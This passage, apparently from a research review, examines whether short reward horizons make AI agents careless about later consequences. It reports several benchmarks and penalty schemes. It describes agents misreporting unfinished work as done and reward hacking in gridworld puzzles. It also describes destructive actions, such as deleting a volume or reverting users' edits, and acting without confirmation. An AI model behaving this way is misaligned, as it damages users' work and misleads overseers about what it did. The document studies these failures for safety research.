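| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 72.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, where the next agent inherits a whole machine, the losses were 20.6 to 34.9 points.

Li and colleagues attribute much of this to acceptance bias, in which the agent relies on the earlier attempt to judge how much is left to do and doesn't recheck the request for what is missing or wrong. The agents looked at the earlier changes in every DeepSWE run, but they kept 86% to 99% of the earlier agent's lines in the runs that failed. Most of the agents also took fewer steps than they did from a clean start.

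Models that started from an earlier agent's work were much less likely to edit the files that the correct solution changes but the earlier agent had not touched. They edited at least one of these files in only 7% to 15% of runs, even though they often opened them, compared with 41% to 48% of runs from a clean start. Lack of ability doesn't explain the failures, since the same models, starting clean, passed 73% to 88% of the tests that the inherited work failed.

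In one DeepSWE task, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected an inherited encryption package and ran the package's own tests, which passed. It submitted after 43 steps without changing a file and reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The 11 hidden tests that had failed at the start all still failed, although the model had passed them all from a clean start.

GPT-6-Sol showed less of this bias. In 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled, it identified the defect and tried to repair it. Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did this in at most two. GPT-6-Sol still lost 32 points, so noticing a fault is not enough to prevent a loss.

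Judging by the clean-start figures, GPT-6-Sol could have roughly doubled its success rate by discarding the inherited work and starting again, and GLM-5.3-Flash could have more than quadrupled its rate. No run on DeepSWE did this. Such a habit would have been risky, though, because the inherited changes had not been committed to the project's history, so on a real machine the agent might have erased a colleague's only copy. Saving the changes elsewhere first would avoid that danger. The experiment also gave agents no reason to suspect that the work was faulty, and it doesn't measure how much a simple warning would have helped.

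### Obsolete code that nobody asked to remove

The opposite failure is leaving in place something that should have been removed. *RepoClean* tests this with 200 tasks from 34 Python projects. It puts code that developers once deleted back into a current version of the project and keeps only the cases where this breaks at least one test file. The correct solution is to delete the restored code. Besides running tests, the benchmark measures deletion coverage, the share of the restored code's non-blank lines that the agent removes.

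The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, removed 76% of the obsolete lines on average but got all the tests to pass in only 23% of tasks. Removing old functions is difficult because current code may still depend on them. All seven models broke tests that had passed before. In one task, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed and then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone. That test passed, but the project's test failed.

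In a smaller experiment closer to everyday use, three models were asked to repair the broken functions in 40 tasks rather than to clean up. Deletion coverage fell by 28 to 37 points, and even the most thorough model removed only 37% of the obsolete code. The score for repaired tests changed by at most 6 points in either direction. Agents could therefore restore much of the broken functionality while leaving most of the dead code behind, and a verifier that ran only the tests would barely detect the difference.

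An agent that follows a narrow instruction may be right to leave other code alone, since the frame condition forbids changes that nobody requested. RepoClean also shows only that agents leave technical debt; it doesn't test how the leftover code affects a later task.

### How much a fuller test suite would have caught

Most of the measured loss comes from defects that existed when the earlier agent stopped. This is true of every case in SWE-Residual, which includes only states that already failed the hidden tests. An ordinary outcome reward based on those tests would have given each of the earlier runs 0, so the cause of the next agent's trouble lies within the reward horizon, even though the trouble itself comes later.

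The same holds for most of the loss in SWE-Maintain. Pairs whose inherited code already failed an earlier test account for roughly nine tenths of the 5.6-point loss on new tasks. In some of these pairs, the agent had failed its own task. In others, it had broken something that an older test checks. A verifier would catch this breakage by continuing to run the old tests.

Unfinished work seems to be a more common problem than excessive or damaging changes. Among the chain errors that *ChainSWE* could trace to a single shared file, earlier omissions clearly outnumbered excessive edits. In *FeatureArc*, only 3.3% of runs whose new features all passed at the end broke behaviour that had worked before.

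In CodeThread, every first step passed the existing tests and would have earned a full reward, yet results on the next task were worse. The judge traced 54 failures to flaws in input and error handling. Those flaws were already in the code after the first step, so better tests could have caught them. Most of the other failures have no identified cause. They may include real later consequences, other untested bugs and chance, in unknown proportions.

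Obsolete code and outdated instructions also remain in the end state, but tests of the program's behavior will miss them unless they break something. Detecting them requires another check, such as comparing the instructions with the current code.

SWE-Maintain gives the clearest example of a true later consequence. An agent had to make parse_crontab, a library for reading schedules, work with Python 3. The developers had added a module-wide definition that kept an old Python 2 name working, while the agent changed only the places its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history used the old name elsewhere. On the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests for the third task failed, in code unrelated to the request.

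No test could have run that code when the agent finished, because nobody had written it yet. Even this example overstates the harm somewhat. People working with the developers' version wrote the new code, and anyone adding it to the agent's version would probably have seen the error the first time they ran it.

Pan and colleagues found a broader pattern of the same kind, though they treat it as exploratory. Among the 619 pairs with sound inherited code, the agent's earlier change was more likely to help if it had touched functions that the next task also needed to modify. An increase of one standard deviation in this overlap went with 2.2 times the odds that the agent would solve a task it had failed when starting from the developers' history. The researchers could calculate the overlap only because they had the developers' next patch. A verifier grading the earlier task would not have that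 patch, so it would have to predict likely next tasks or try some out.

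## Whether the reward horizon causes careless behaviour

A reward that doesn't depend on later consequences doesn't favour harmful ones over harmless ones, so an agent trained on it should mostly keep the habits it started with. The claim that the reward horizon causes careless behaviour therefore needs further premises, each of which could be false.

### What turns indifference into a push

Suppose that care raises an agent's chance of passing from *p*₀ to *p*₁ but takes *k* extra steps, and that the reward deducts λ for each step. The expected difference in reward between a careful run and a careless one is

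$$\Delta R = (p_1 - p_0) - \lambda k$$

Training discourages care only if the net effect of care on reward is negative. In the earlier example of four runs, the five extra checks reduced the reward by 0.05 and brought no gain in return. If they had raised the pass rate by more than five percentage points, training would have favoured them despite the penalty.

The causal argument therefore holds only if care takes more steps than it saves within the episode. This is sometimes true, as when an agent inspects a folder before emptying it, but leaving the folder alone takes no steps.

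Training must also favour fewer steps or faster success. A plain outcome reward doesn't penalise extra steps, though a turn limit can have that effect if careful runs are more likely to hit it. Some methods favour speed directly. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained customer-service agents with a method that compares turns from different runs that reached the same situation. The method discounts the final reward by 5% for each remaining turn, so a success that takes five turns longer counts for about 23% less.

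For the reward horizon to cause careless behaviour, training must also weaken the careful habits that a model learned earlier. A model usually starts agent training with some tendency to ask before deleting things. Random variation between runs can shift a habit that the reward doesn't measure, but many developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which helps preserve old habits. Any carelessness learned in a sandbox must then carry over to real machines.

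### Other reasons an agent might be careless

The simplest alternative explanation for careless behaviour is that the agents lack ability. The agents in *RepoClean* that broke working tests while removing old code had to work out which parts the program still needed, and they got it wrong. A longer reward horizon might not have prevented these mistakes.

False beliefs about the environment are harder to separate from training. Cursor's agent guessed that deleting a volume would affect only a test system, and that guess would be right in nearly every sandbox. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar problem in OpenAI's coding models, which were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made during the run. An agent that has always worked alone may reasonably take an unexpected edit for its own mistake and revert it, although OpenAI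 doesn't say whether this was the cause.

OpenAI responded by adding a simulated user to training who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for leaving them in place. The score for avoiding destructive actions rose from 66% to 76% and then 88% across Codex models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The new training put another person's work inside the episode and graded what happened to it. The improvement is good evidence that training can change this behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the original problem was a false belief or a missing penalty.

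Unclear instructions are another possible cause of careless behaviour. OpenAI points out that a request such as "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous command. If the user meant "remove the temporary files" and the agent removes everything that isn't under version control, the wording is part of the cause.

Models may also pick up careless habits from human text before any reinforcement learning. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, cite earlier work that traces one such habit, filling in a missing value instead of asking for it, to training on next-word prediction.

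Kovalenko and Redchych's own experiment shows that carelessness can increase without any reward. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on example conversations in which the agent asks before every irreversible action. On the office tools used in training, the original model made 94 unconfirmed deletions, messages and similar calls in 498 tasks, and the first fine-tuned version made none. But on shopping tools the model had never seen, unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to between 24 and 37 in 547 tasks, depending on the version of the training data.

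When asked to buy an item, the fine-tuned models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 tasks. If the customer then objected to the wording of the reply, the models paid again. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to ask in response to the names of particular tools. The models were trained to imitate examples, without any reward, so a reward horizon can't explain the result. The result is also a reason not to assume that care learned on one kind of consequence will transfer to another.

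### Side effects in a small grid

The AI Safety Gridworlds are puzzles from 2017 with two separate scores. The agent receives the observed reward, while the hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turns the puzzles into text for language models. The prompt shows the grid and lists the possible moves but doesn't explain the goal or the rules.

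One puzzle, based on the game Sokoban, tests for side effects. A box blocks the direct route to the goal, and the agent can push it but not pull it. Pushing the box into a corner is irreversible and lowers only the hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao ran four models on this puzzle without training them on it:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
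| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

In another adaptation of the puzzle, described below, the hidden penalty for pushing the box into the corner is 10 points. If the penalty is the same here, the models pushed the box into the corner in at least roughly two thirds of episodes. But nobody had told them that the box's position mattered, and a person with the same prompt might do the same. The models' makers had also already trained them in other ways, so this test can't isolate the effect of any particular reward.

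Çağatan and Zhao did run reinforcement learning, using GRPO on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, but not on the Sokoban puzzle. They covered four others:

- Absent Supervisor has a shortcut that costs observed reward only when a supervisor is present.
- In Boat Race, the agent can collect points by stepping back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps.
- Island Navigation asks the agent to reach a goal without entering the water.
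- Distributional Shift moves the obstacles between training and testing.

None of these puzzles measures damage that outlasts the task, so the training runs provide no direct evidence about side effects. They do show what happens when a shortcut earns reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both observed reward and hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. After training, the two larger models reached an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race with a hidden reward near zero, although completing laps would have earned about 50. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden, so it got better at what the designers wanted, but by less than its observed reward increased.

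Each of these shortcuts earned more observed reward than the agent's previous behaviour, so the results show an incentive to take the shortcuts, not just the lack of an incentive to avoid them. Island Navigation shows how a step penalty can create such an incentive. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Entering the water ended the episode, which lost less reward than wandering around at a penalty of one point per step, so training reinforced the mistake. The false belief and the step penalty both contributed, and the runs don't separate their effects.

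Çağatan and Zhao also tested the effect of unclear instructions directly. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. The Thinking version reached 48 without being told the goal. Clearer instructions therefore closed a little over half the gap between the two models, and the rest may reflect ability.

### Feedback from the reward alone

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave agents repeated attempts at the Sokoban puzzle. The models' weights stayed fixed, but after every three attempts the model rewrote its own instructions based on the results, for three rounds. The safe route takes two more steps than the harmful one, which lowers the visible reward by exactly two points.

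Agents that saw only the visible reward typically ended with 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones. Agents that also received a warning after each dangerous step ended with 43 of each. This fits the idea that saving a few steps is enough to make an agent accept irreversible damage. But agents with fixed instructions and no feedback did about as badly, with hidden scores of 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35 for Gemini 3 Flash. The reward-only feedback mostly failed to correct a preference the models already had.

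A version with a database shows the same pattern. The agent can change the database's structure step by step or replace it all at once. Replacement earns two extra points but permanently loses data. With fixed instructions, both models typically chose replacement in all five episodes. The task description had presented replacement simply as the faster option.

A larger problem with the reward-only condition is that its agents received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, even if they had just destroyed something. Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone degrades safety, but a sensible agent might have read that message as approval. In Boat Race, the reward-only version of Claude moved from a safe route to one that scored worse even on visible reward, so reward-seeking alone can't explain that change.

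### Habits that disappeared during training

The clearest sign that outcome training can make an agent less careful is in an appendix to Bao and colleagues' work. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to handle requests in a simulated shop, with another language model playing the customer. The reward depended only on the final state of the database. In a later test, they replaced the customer's "yes" to a proposed change with a note that the reply was inaudible. The untrained agent asked again in 74% of cases and went ahead with the change in 18%, while the trained agent went ahead in 78%.

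This run used ordinary GRPO, without the discount for slow success, so the habit weakened even though the reward had no explicit penalty for asking. One explanation is that customers in training spoke clearly and usually agreed, so the agent could learn to act after any reply. The reward still depended partly on the customer's answer, because making a change the customer had refused would probably have left the database in the wrong state. But the agent got no practice at handling an answer it couldn't hear.

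Agents still seem to ask for a missing detail when the task depends on it. In a separate run, Bao and colleagues trained agents with customers whose sentences were often inaudible. When an order number, address or similar detail was missing, those agents asked for it in 76% of cases.

The confirmation result is a side finding from one model, and the customers in the test had agreed, so going ahead did no harm. The missing "yes" also falls before the reward horizon, so a better grader could have checked for it. The result supports the premise that training can erode habits the reward doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that a later reward horizon would have preserved them.

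Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, observed a larger loss of early look-ups in a voice assistant. When a customer says "the weather in Denver" early in a long sentence, the assistant can look up the forecast before the customer has finished speaking. After earlier stages of training, it did so in 100% of the relevant episodes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, thorough and brief answers, but not acting early, reduced the rate to 21%. With a reward that included timing, the rate was 61%, with about the same share of correct answers.

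Li and Shi sum this up as a rule that optimisation trades away whatever the reward omits. This is evidence about later consequences only by analogy, because an early look-up is a matter of speed, not care, and happens during the episode, where the training system can observe and reward it. The reward for correct answers may also have favoured waiting, rather than leaving timing unrewarded, because acting on half a sentence risks looking up the wrong thing. And a habit that starts at 100% can only fall, so even random changes during training would reduce it.

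### An agent that became more careful

A plain task reward can also teach care. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 72 AppWorld tasks. Its reward was the share of each task's tests that it passed. Success on the standard test set rose from 39% to 71%, and several habits changed:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
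|---|---|---|
| Documentation look-ups per run | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Uses of "assume" and related words per run | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| Uses of "dummy" per run, usually for an invented value | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| How often the agent gave up after a failed call | 0.23 | 0.076 |

In one task, the agent had to send payment reminders to the user's roommates. The original model assumed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people, while the trained model looked them up in the phone's contacts. Reading documentation and searching contacts take extra calls, but they helped the agent pass, and the reward did not penalise extra steps. In the formula above, *p*₁ was higher than *p*₀ and λ was zero, so training reinforced careful behaviour.

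This is strong evidence against the broad claim that outcome rewards make agents careless. It is less informative about care whose benefits come only after the episode. AppWorld's tests check for unrequested changes as well as requested ones, so the reward partly covered unrequested changes, although Abrich found duplicates that the tests miss. Chen and colleagues don't list unrequested changes among the habits they tracked, so we can't tell from the improvement in success whether such changes became rarer.

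Later work by Li and Shi on *RLVP* comes closer. They trained agents on simulated system administration and customer service tasks, which had rules that didn't affect the outcome, such as reading a record before changing it. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode, while agents also penalised for violations almost never did. This comparison doesn't show that outcome training made agents more likely to break the rules, since that would require knowing how often they broke them before training.

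Together with the AppWorld results, it suggests a narrower causal claim, which is that outcome training builds the kinds of care that help an agent pass but does nothing to preserve other kinds. Whether those other kinds then decline depends on what else the reward favours and on how well established they were in the model before training.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train several copies of one model on the same tasks, split into two groups. For one group, the reward would cover only what happened before the task ended. For the other, the environment would keep running and the reward would also cover later events, such as scheduled jobs running, a simulated colleague looking for a backup, or another agent attempting the next change. Researchers would then compare both groups with the original model on kinds of later events that neither group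 was trained on.

The test would need to use different kinds of consequences from those in training, because otherwise the second group might only learn a list of things not to delete. If training covered backups and scheduled jobs, for example, the test could involve forgotten servers, changes to other people's records and code that someone must later extend. Running both groups with and without a penalty for each step would test whether that penalty encourages carelessness.

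The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Reward horizon | Agents with the short horizon do more later harm than the original model, while agents with a graded aftermath do not |
| Weak ability | Harm falls mainly when the tasks become easier or the model becomes more capable |
| False beliefs | Telling agents that the machine is real and will not be reset removes most of the harm |
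| Unclear instructions | Stating what the agent must preserve removes most of the harm in both groups |
| Habits from human text | The original model already does most of the harm, and the short horizon adds little |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For instance, a short horizon might teach an agent to treat every machine as disposable. A warning would then prevent the harm, even though training had caused the behaviour.

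A third group would help to rule out the possibility that any extra reward changes behaviour. Its environment would also keep running, but the training system would shuffle the aftermath scores among runs of the same task. If this group became as careful as the one with genuine scores, the content of the aftermath couldn't be the reason for the added care.

The experiment would also need about 900 independent test runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful outcomes from 20% to 15%. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times too, because Bao and colleagues found that three training runs with identical settings differed by up to 6.1 points in task success.

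Existing studies include parts of this design, but none varied how far the reward reached while holding everything else fixed. Bao and colleagues compared an agent before and after outcome training but did not grade the aftermath. OpenAI graded how its model treated another person's edits, then tested it on the same kind of harm. Kovalenko and Redchych tested unfamiliar tools but trained without a reward.

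## Training agents on consequences that come later

To train an agent on what happens after a task, a developer needs an environment that keeps running and a way to score the results. The developer can estimate which later tasks are still possible after the agent's work, run the environment for longer, or ask people how things turned out. Some developers don't score later consequences and instead train the agent on the actions that tend to cause problems.

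### Rewarding the tasks that remain possible

Side effects matter largely because someone may want to do something else in the same environment afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues turn this into a reward. The training system imagines a second task that starts from the state the agent has reached, without a reset, and pays the agent according to how quickly a perfect agent could finish it:

$$r_{\text{future}} = \beta D \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad v_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{n_i}\right]$$

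- *r*_future is the extra reward for the state that the agent has reached.
- *β* is the weight of future tasks relative to the current one.
- *D* is 1 if the episode ends in that state and 1 − γ otherwise.
- *p*ᵢ is the probability that the next task will be task *i*.
- *v*ᵢ is the value of task *i* to an agent that pursues it perfectly.
- *n*ᵢ is the number of steps that such an agent needs, from that state, to reach the task's goal.
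- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is an average over chance.

Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. *D* is smaller before the end because the probability that the episode stops at that step and the next task begins is 1 − γ.

Suppose γ is 0.9, *β* is 1, and an episode has just ended with three equally likely tasks ahead, which need 2, 3 and 5 steps. The term is then

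$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5}{3} = \frac{0.81 + 0.729 + 0.590}{3} \approx 0.71$$

If the agent has deleted a file that the third task needs, that task is impossible and its value is zero. The term drops to (0.81 + 0.729) / 3, or about 0.51. In the earlier example of four runs, the careless run scored 0.05 higher than the careful one because it took fewer steps. A loss of 0.20 would reverse that, even if *β* were only 0.3.

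The term also falls when a loss is only partial. If messy code makes the third task take 10 steps instead of 5, the value of that task falls from 0.59 to 0.35 and the whole term falls by about 0.08.

An older approach rewards the agent for keeping the starting state within reach. This is the same formula with only one future task, which is to restore the starting state. It works badly when the current task requires an irreversible action. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, which puts the starting state out of reach, so it loses no further reward if it also sets fire to the kitchen. When the formula includes many future tasks, the fire reduces the reward far more than breaking the eggs does.

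### The incentive to interfere

An agent rewarded for keeping future options open has a reason to protect them from everyone, including people entitled to use them up. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its own goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. It takes the dish because no future task involving the sushi can succeed once the person eats it. On a shared computer, the equivalent might be a colleague's scheduled job that is about to delete an old folder. If the third task above depends on that folder, blocking the job is worth 0.20 to the agent.

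Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They set aside the reward for the current task and compare the agent's options with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The incentive exists if some other policy would earn more of the extra reward than the baseline.

To remove it, the training system runs the baseline policy from the same starting state for the same number of steps, which leads to a reference state. It then imagines two agents attempting each future task, one from each state, and pays only once both have reached the goal. If the agent in the reference state needs *m*ᵢ steps, the value of task *i* becomes

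$$v_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(n_i,\, m_i)}\right]$$

In the folder example, the colleague's job runs in the reference copy, so the third task is impossible there and earns no reward. The agent gets 0.51 whether it blocks the job or lets it run. But if the agent itself deletes a folder that would otherwise have survived, it still loses the full 0.20. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this version has no interference incentive in deterministic environments.

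It also gives the agent no credit for preventing harm that it didn't cause. If a disk is about to fill up and corrupt a database, the default already includes the corrupted database. This seems acceptable for most coding tasks, since the user can always ask the agent to fix the disk.

### Where the comparison should start

Suppose an agent has to leave a house and go to a store. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent should close the door behind it, but whether the reward encourages this depends on the baseline.

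Suppose an agent opens a door to go outside, and a vase will later break unless the agent closes the door behind it. One way to penalize this consequence is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent then receives a penalty for opening the door, because a forecast shows the vase breaking, but it gains nothing by closing the door afterwards. Once it is outside, doing nothing would leave the vase to break, so the comparison treats the broken vase as the default. The other option is to compare the agent with a copy that did nothing from the start. In that copy's case the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this second comparison. The same reasoning applies to an agent that pauses a nightly backup to change a database and then has to remember to resume the backup.

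Two years earlier, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues had favoured the step-by-step comparison in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), for a reason that is still somewhat persuasive. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing from the start. If the agent is penalized for every difference from that default, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. They call this offsetting.

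In both examples the agent undoes its own effect. It should close the door, because the open door was incidental to the task, but it shouldn't return the vase, which it was supposed to save. This problem is smaller for coding agents with an outcome reward, because the verifier checks the end state and an agent that undid its own work would fail the task. The comparison from the start therefore suits them better.

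The same 2018 paper sets out two penalties based on lost or changed options. With *s* as the current state and *s*′ as the baseline state, they are

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big), \qquad d_{AU} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s') - V_r(s)\big|$$

Relative reachability, on the left, measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state *x*, averaged over all states. *R* is close to 1 for a state that is easy to reach and 0 for one that is impossible to reach. Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation, on the right, uses a set of reward functions *r* instead of states and measures how much the best achievable score on each has changed. As usually defined, relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains. An agent that picked up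 an administrator's access token might therefore be penalized under attainable utility, because it could now do more, but not under relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues combined both measures with the step-by-step baseline, and in small grids both avoided interference, offsetting and the omelette problem. In deterministic environments, the later future-task reward with a baseline creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

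### Obstacles on a real computer

The future-task reward has also worked only in small grids. There, the agent trained without a baseline took the sushi, while the agent trained with one avoided both interference and side effects. A grid has so few states that a program can consider every one as a possible goal, and Krakovna and colleagues give each equal probability. A computer has vastly more possible states, almost all of them meaningless arrangements of data, so a uniform average would give a colleague's database no more weight than random noise. Someone has to supply a list of plausible next tasks instead, perhaps from the project's history, as Pan and colleagues did for SWE-Maintain.

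The formula also assumes a perfect agent for each future task. In practice, the developer would have to run a real agent on each task and see whether it succeeds. A group of 16 runs with five future tasks would require 80 extra episodes, plus five from the reference state, so training would need more than six times as many episodes.

The results would also be noisy. In SWE-Maintain, agents did 5.6 points worse on the next task when they started from their own earlier work. If success rates are near one half, a gap that size reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 640 attempts from each of two end states. Training averages over many episodes, so it doesn't have to settle every comparison, but learning from a signal this weak would be slow.

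A baseline is easier to produce here because a training system can copy the sandbox and leave the copy alone. But the untouched copy may be the wrong baseline if a human engineer would otherwise have done the work. In that case the default is the engineer's version of the code, which Pan and colleagues used for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues leave open which baseline to use.

### A 90-day episode with closing charges

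Another approach is to make the episode long enough for consequences to arrive, then assign a value to whatever is still outstanding at the end. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) does this with SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler of fresh produce. An agent runs the buying desk for 90 days. Each morning it starts a new conversation with only its own notes and the company's records, and it can make up to 60 tool calls before moving to the next day.

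The agent's decisions have delayed costs. Sales records don't show customers who found an empty shelf and left. Restaurants and caterers that receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks, and the agent loses two thirds of their business after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. The agent can protect these customers with a standing order to buy any missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price, but this uses up cash that it needs for normal stock.

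The verifier grades once, after the last day:

$$\text{Profit} = R - (G + W + K + O + L)$$

Here *R* is revenue, *G* the cost of the goods sold, *W* the cost of spoiled or unsaleable stock, *K* compensation for short deliveries, *O* the running costs and *L* a charge for lost customers.

Two parts of this formula act as terminal values. *W* includes stock left on the final day that the business can't expect to sell before it expires. *L* is a charge of 30% of the price of orders lost over the 28 days after the episode because of earlier short deliveries. If a restaurant's orders have fallen by $50 a day, the charge is 28 × $50 × 0.3, or $420. Without this charge, an agent could neglect its customers in the last few weeks and finish before they reacted, like the simulated robot that threw itself forward at the end of its episode.

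The accuracy of the charge depends on the forecast behind it. In SMB Bench, the designers wrote both the customers' behaviour and the charge, so they could make the two agree. Even so, the charge counts only 28 days of a customer's absence, even if the customer would have stayed away for a year. For a coding agent, there is no comparable rule for predicting how often a colleague will need a missing backup.

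Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models on 18 versions of the task, three times each, and scored 859 runs. They compared the models with simpler programs, including a fixed buying rule that looks at the last 14 days of demand, orders from the cheapest supplier and never adapts:

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program with perfect knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
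| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Of the 16 models, only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 beat the fixed rule. Part of the gap between the other models and the rule comes from under-buying, which has little to do with delay. In 107 of 136 cases where an agent had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the amount it had forecast.

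### Noticing a consequence and acting on it

A closer study of nine models covered 323 runs in which short deliveries could drive customers away. In 69 runs (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In 12 of those 69 (3.7% of the total), it also extended protection to all six regular customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but did not act on it within three mornings in any of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on the protection until day 71.

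These percentages make the agents look worse than they were, because some models had protected most customers early on and had little left to change. GPT-6 Astra, for example, covered 93.5% of the relevant products by day 14. A fairer measure is how much more each model increased its protection between day 14 and day 88 than the same model did in a control business whose customers never leave. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points and was not clearly above zero for any model. Within a single run, agents mostly failed to learn from the delayed consequence, even when they had a month or two to do so.

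Some runs were exceptions. In one, Gemini 4 Argon protected two customers on day 2. On day 10 it detected that the other four, but not those two, had halved their orders, and it protected all four that morning.

### Practising from saved mornings

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. They took recorded runs by stronger models, restored the simulator to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen continue from there four times. All four continuations shared the same past and the same random events. Each got a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. They started from these late mornings because running every training episode for the full 90 days would take a lot of compute and make it hard to tell which morning's decision had mattered.

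Other methods had failed. Optimising a daily score for restocking single items raised that score, but profit over 90 days fell. The short reward horizon may explain this, but the score also ignored costs that products share, such as delivery fees, which could be the cause instead. An older Qwen model trained to imitate 65,235 recorded tool calls broke down in 17 of 24 test continuations and never beat the original run.

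Rewarding profit in dollars caused a different problem. A crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000, which lowered the group's average so much that any run that didn't crash looked excellent, even if it had earned thousands of dollars less than the original. As training continued, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the 1-or-0 reward. This result suggests that large penalties for rare disasters, an obvious addition to a terminal value, can obscure all other differences between runs.

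The final test used a business that the model had never seen, with 12 runs before training and 12 after:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per run that the agent withdrew customers' protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Runs that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Correct recognition that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

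The gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, which gives a 95% interval of about −$700 to +$3,700, so the training may have had no effect on profit. If the true gain is about $1,489, it would take roughly 28 runs of each version for the estimate to reach twice its standard error.

The change in behaviour is clearer. The trained model recognised about as often as before that sales understate demand when items are out of stock, but it was much less likely to withdraw its customers' protection. However, the test instructions required both versions to protect every customer from the first day, a rule the researchers had derived from other businesses' records. Training seems to have helped the model follow that rule more consistently rather than discover it. The trained model also spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, because it kept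 too little stock to meet its commitments cheaply.

Of the studies here, this one comes closest to training on real later consequences, because the reward depended on events up to 30 days after a decision. But it involved only 64 continuations in total, and it had no comparison group that differed only in having a shorter reward horizon.

### Users as verifiers

The actions of deployed agents already have real later consequences, and users comment on them. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that users are the most faithful verifiers because they know what they wanted. The team extracts training signals from users' messages to coding agents and from users' behavior. Training on these signals improved results on five internal benchmarks, with a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one private benchmark.

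That is evidence that feedback from users can improve a coding agent, but not evidence about later consequences, which the benchmarks may not measure. Most reactions probably come within minutes, while the user is still looking at the result. A user who returns the next day to complain that a test server is still running gives the developer information about a later consequence that a discarded sandbox can't, but only if the developer can connect the complaint to the earlier session. When the person affected is a colleague who never spoke to the agent, there may be no feedback at all.

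Users also judge an agent's work partly by what the agent tells them. In Li's experiment with unreliable services, agents that had created duplicates reported the task as completed 90% of the time. A satisfied reply to such a report would reward the duplicate along with the rest of the work.

### Showing evaluators a simulated future

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's ratings of a model's answers become its reward, but people rate an answer before they know how it turns out. *RLHS* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, instead simulates what happens after the user takes the advice and shows the evaluator that outcome before asking for a rating. A recommendation that sounds good but leads to a bad purchase should then score poorly.

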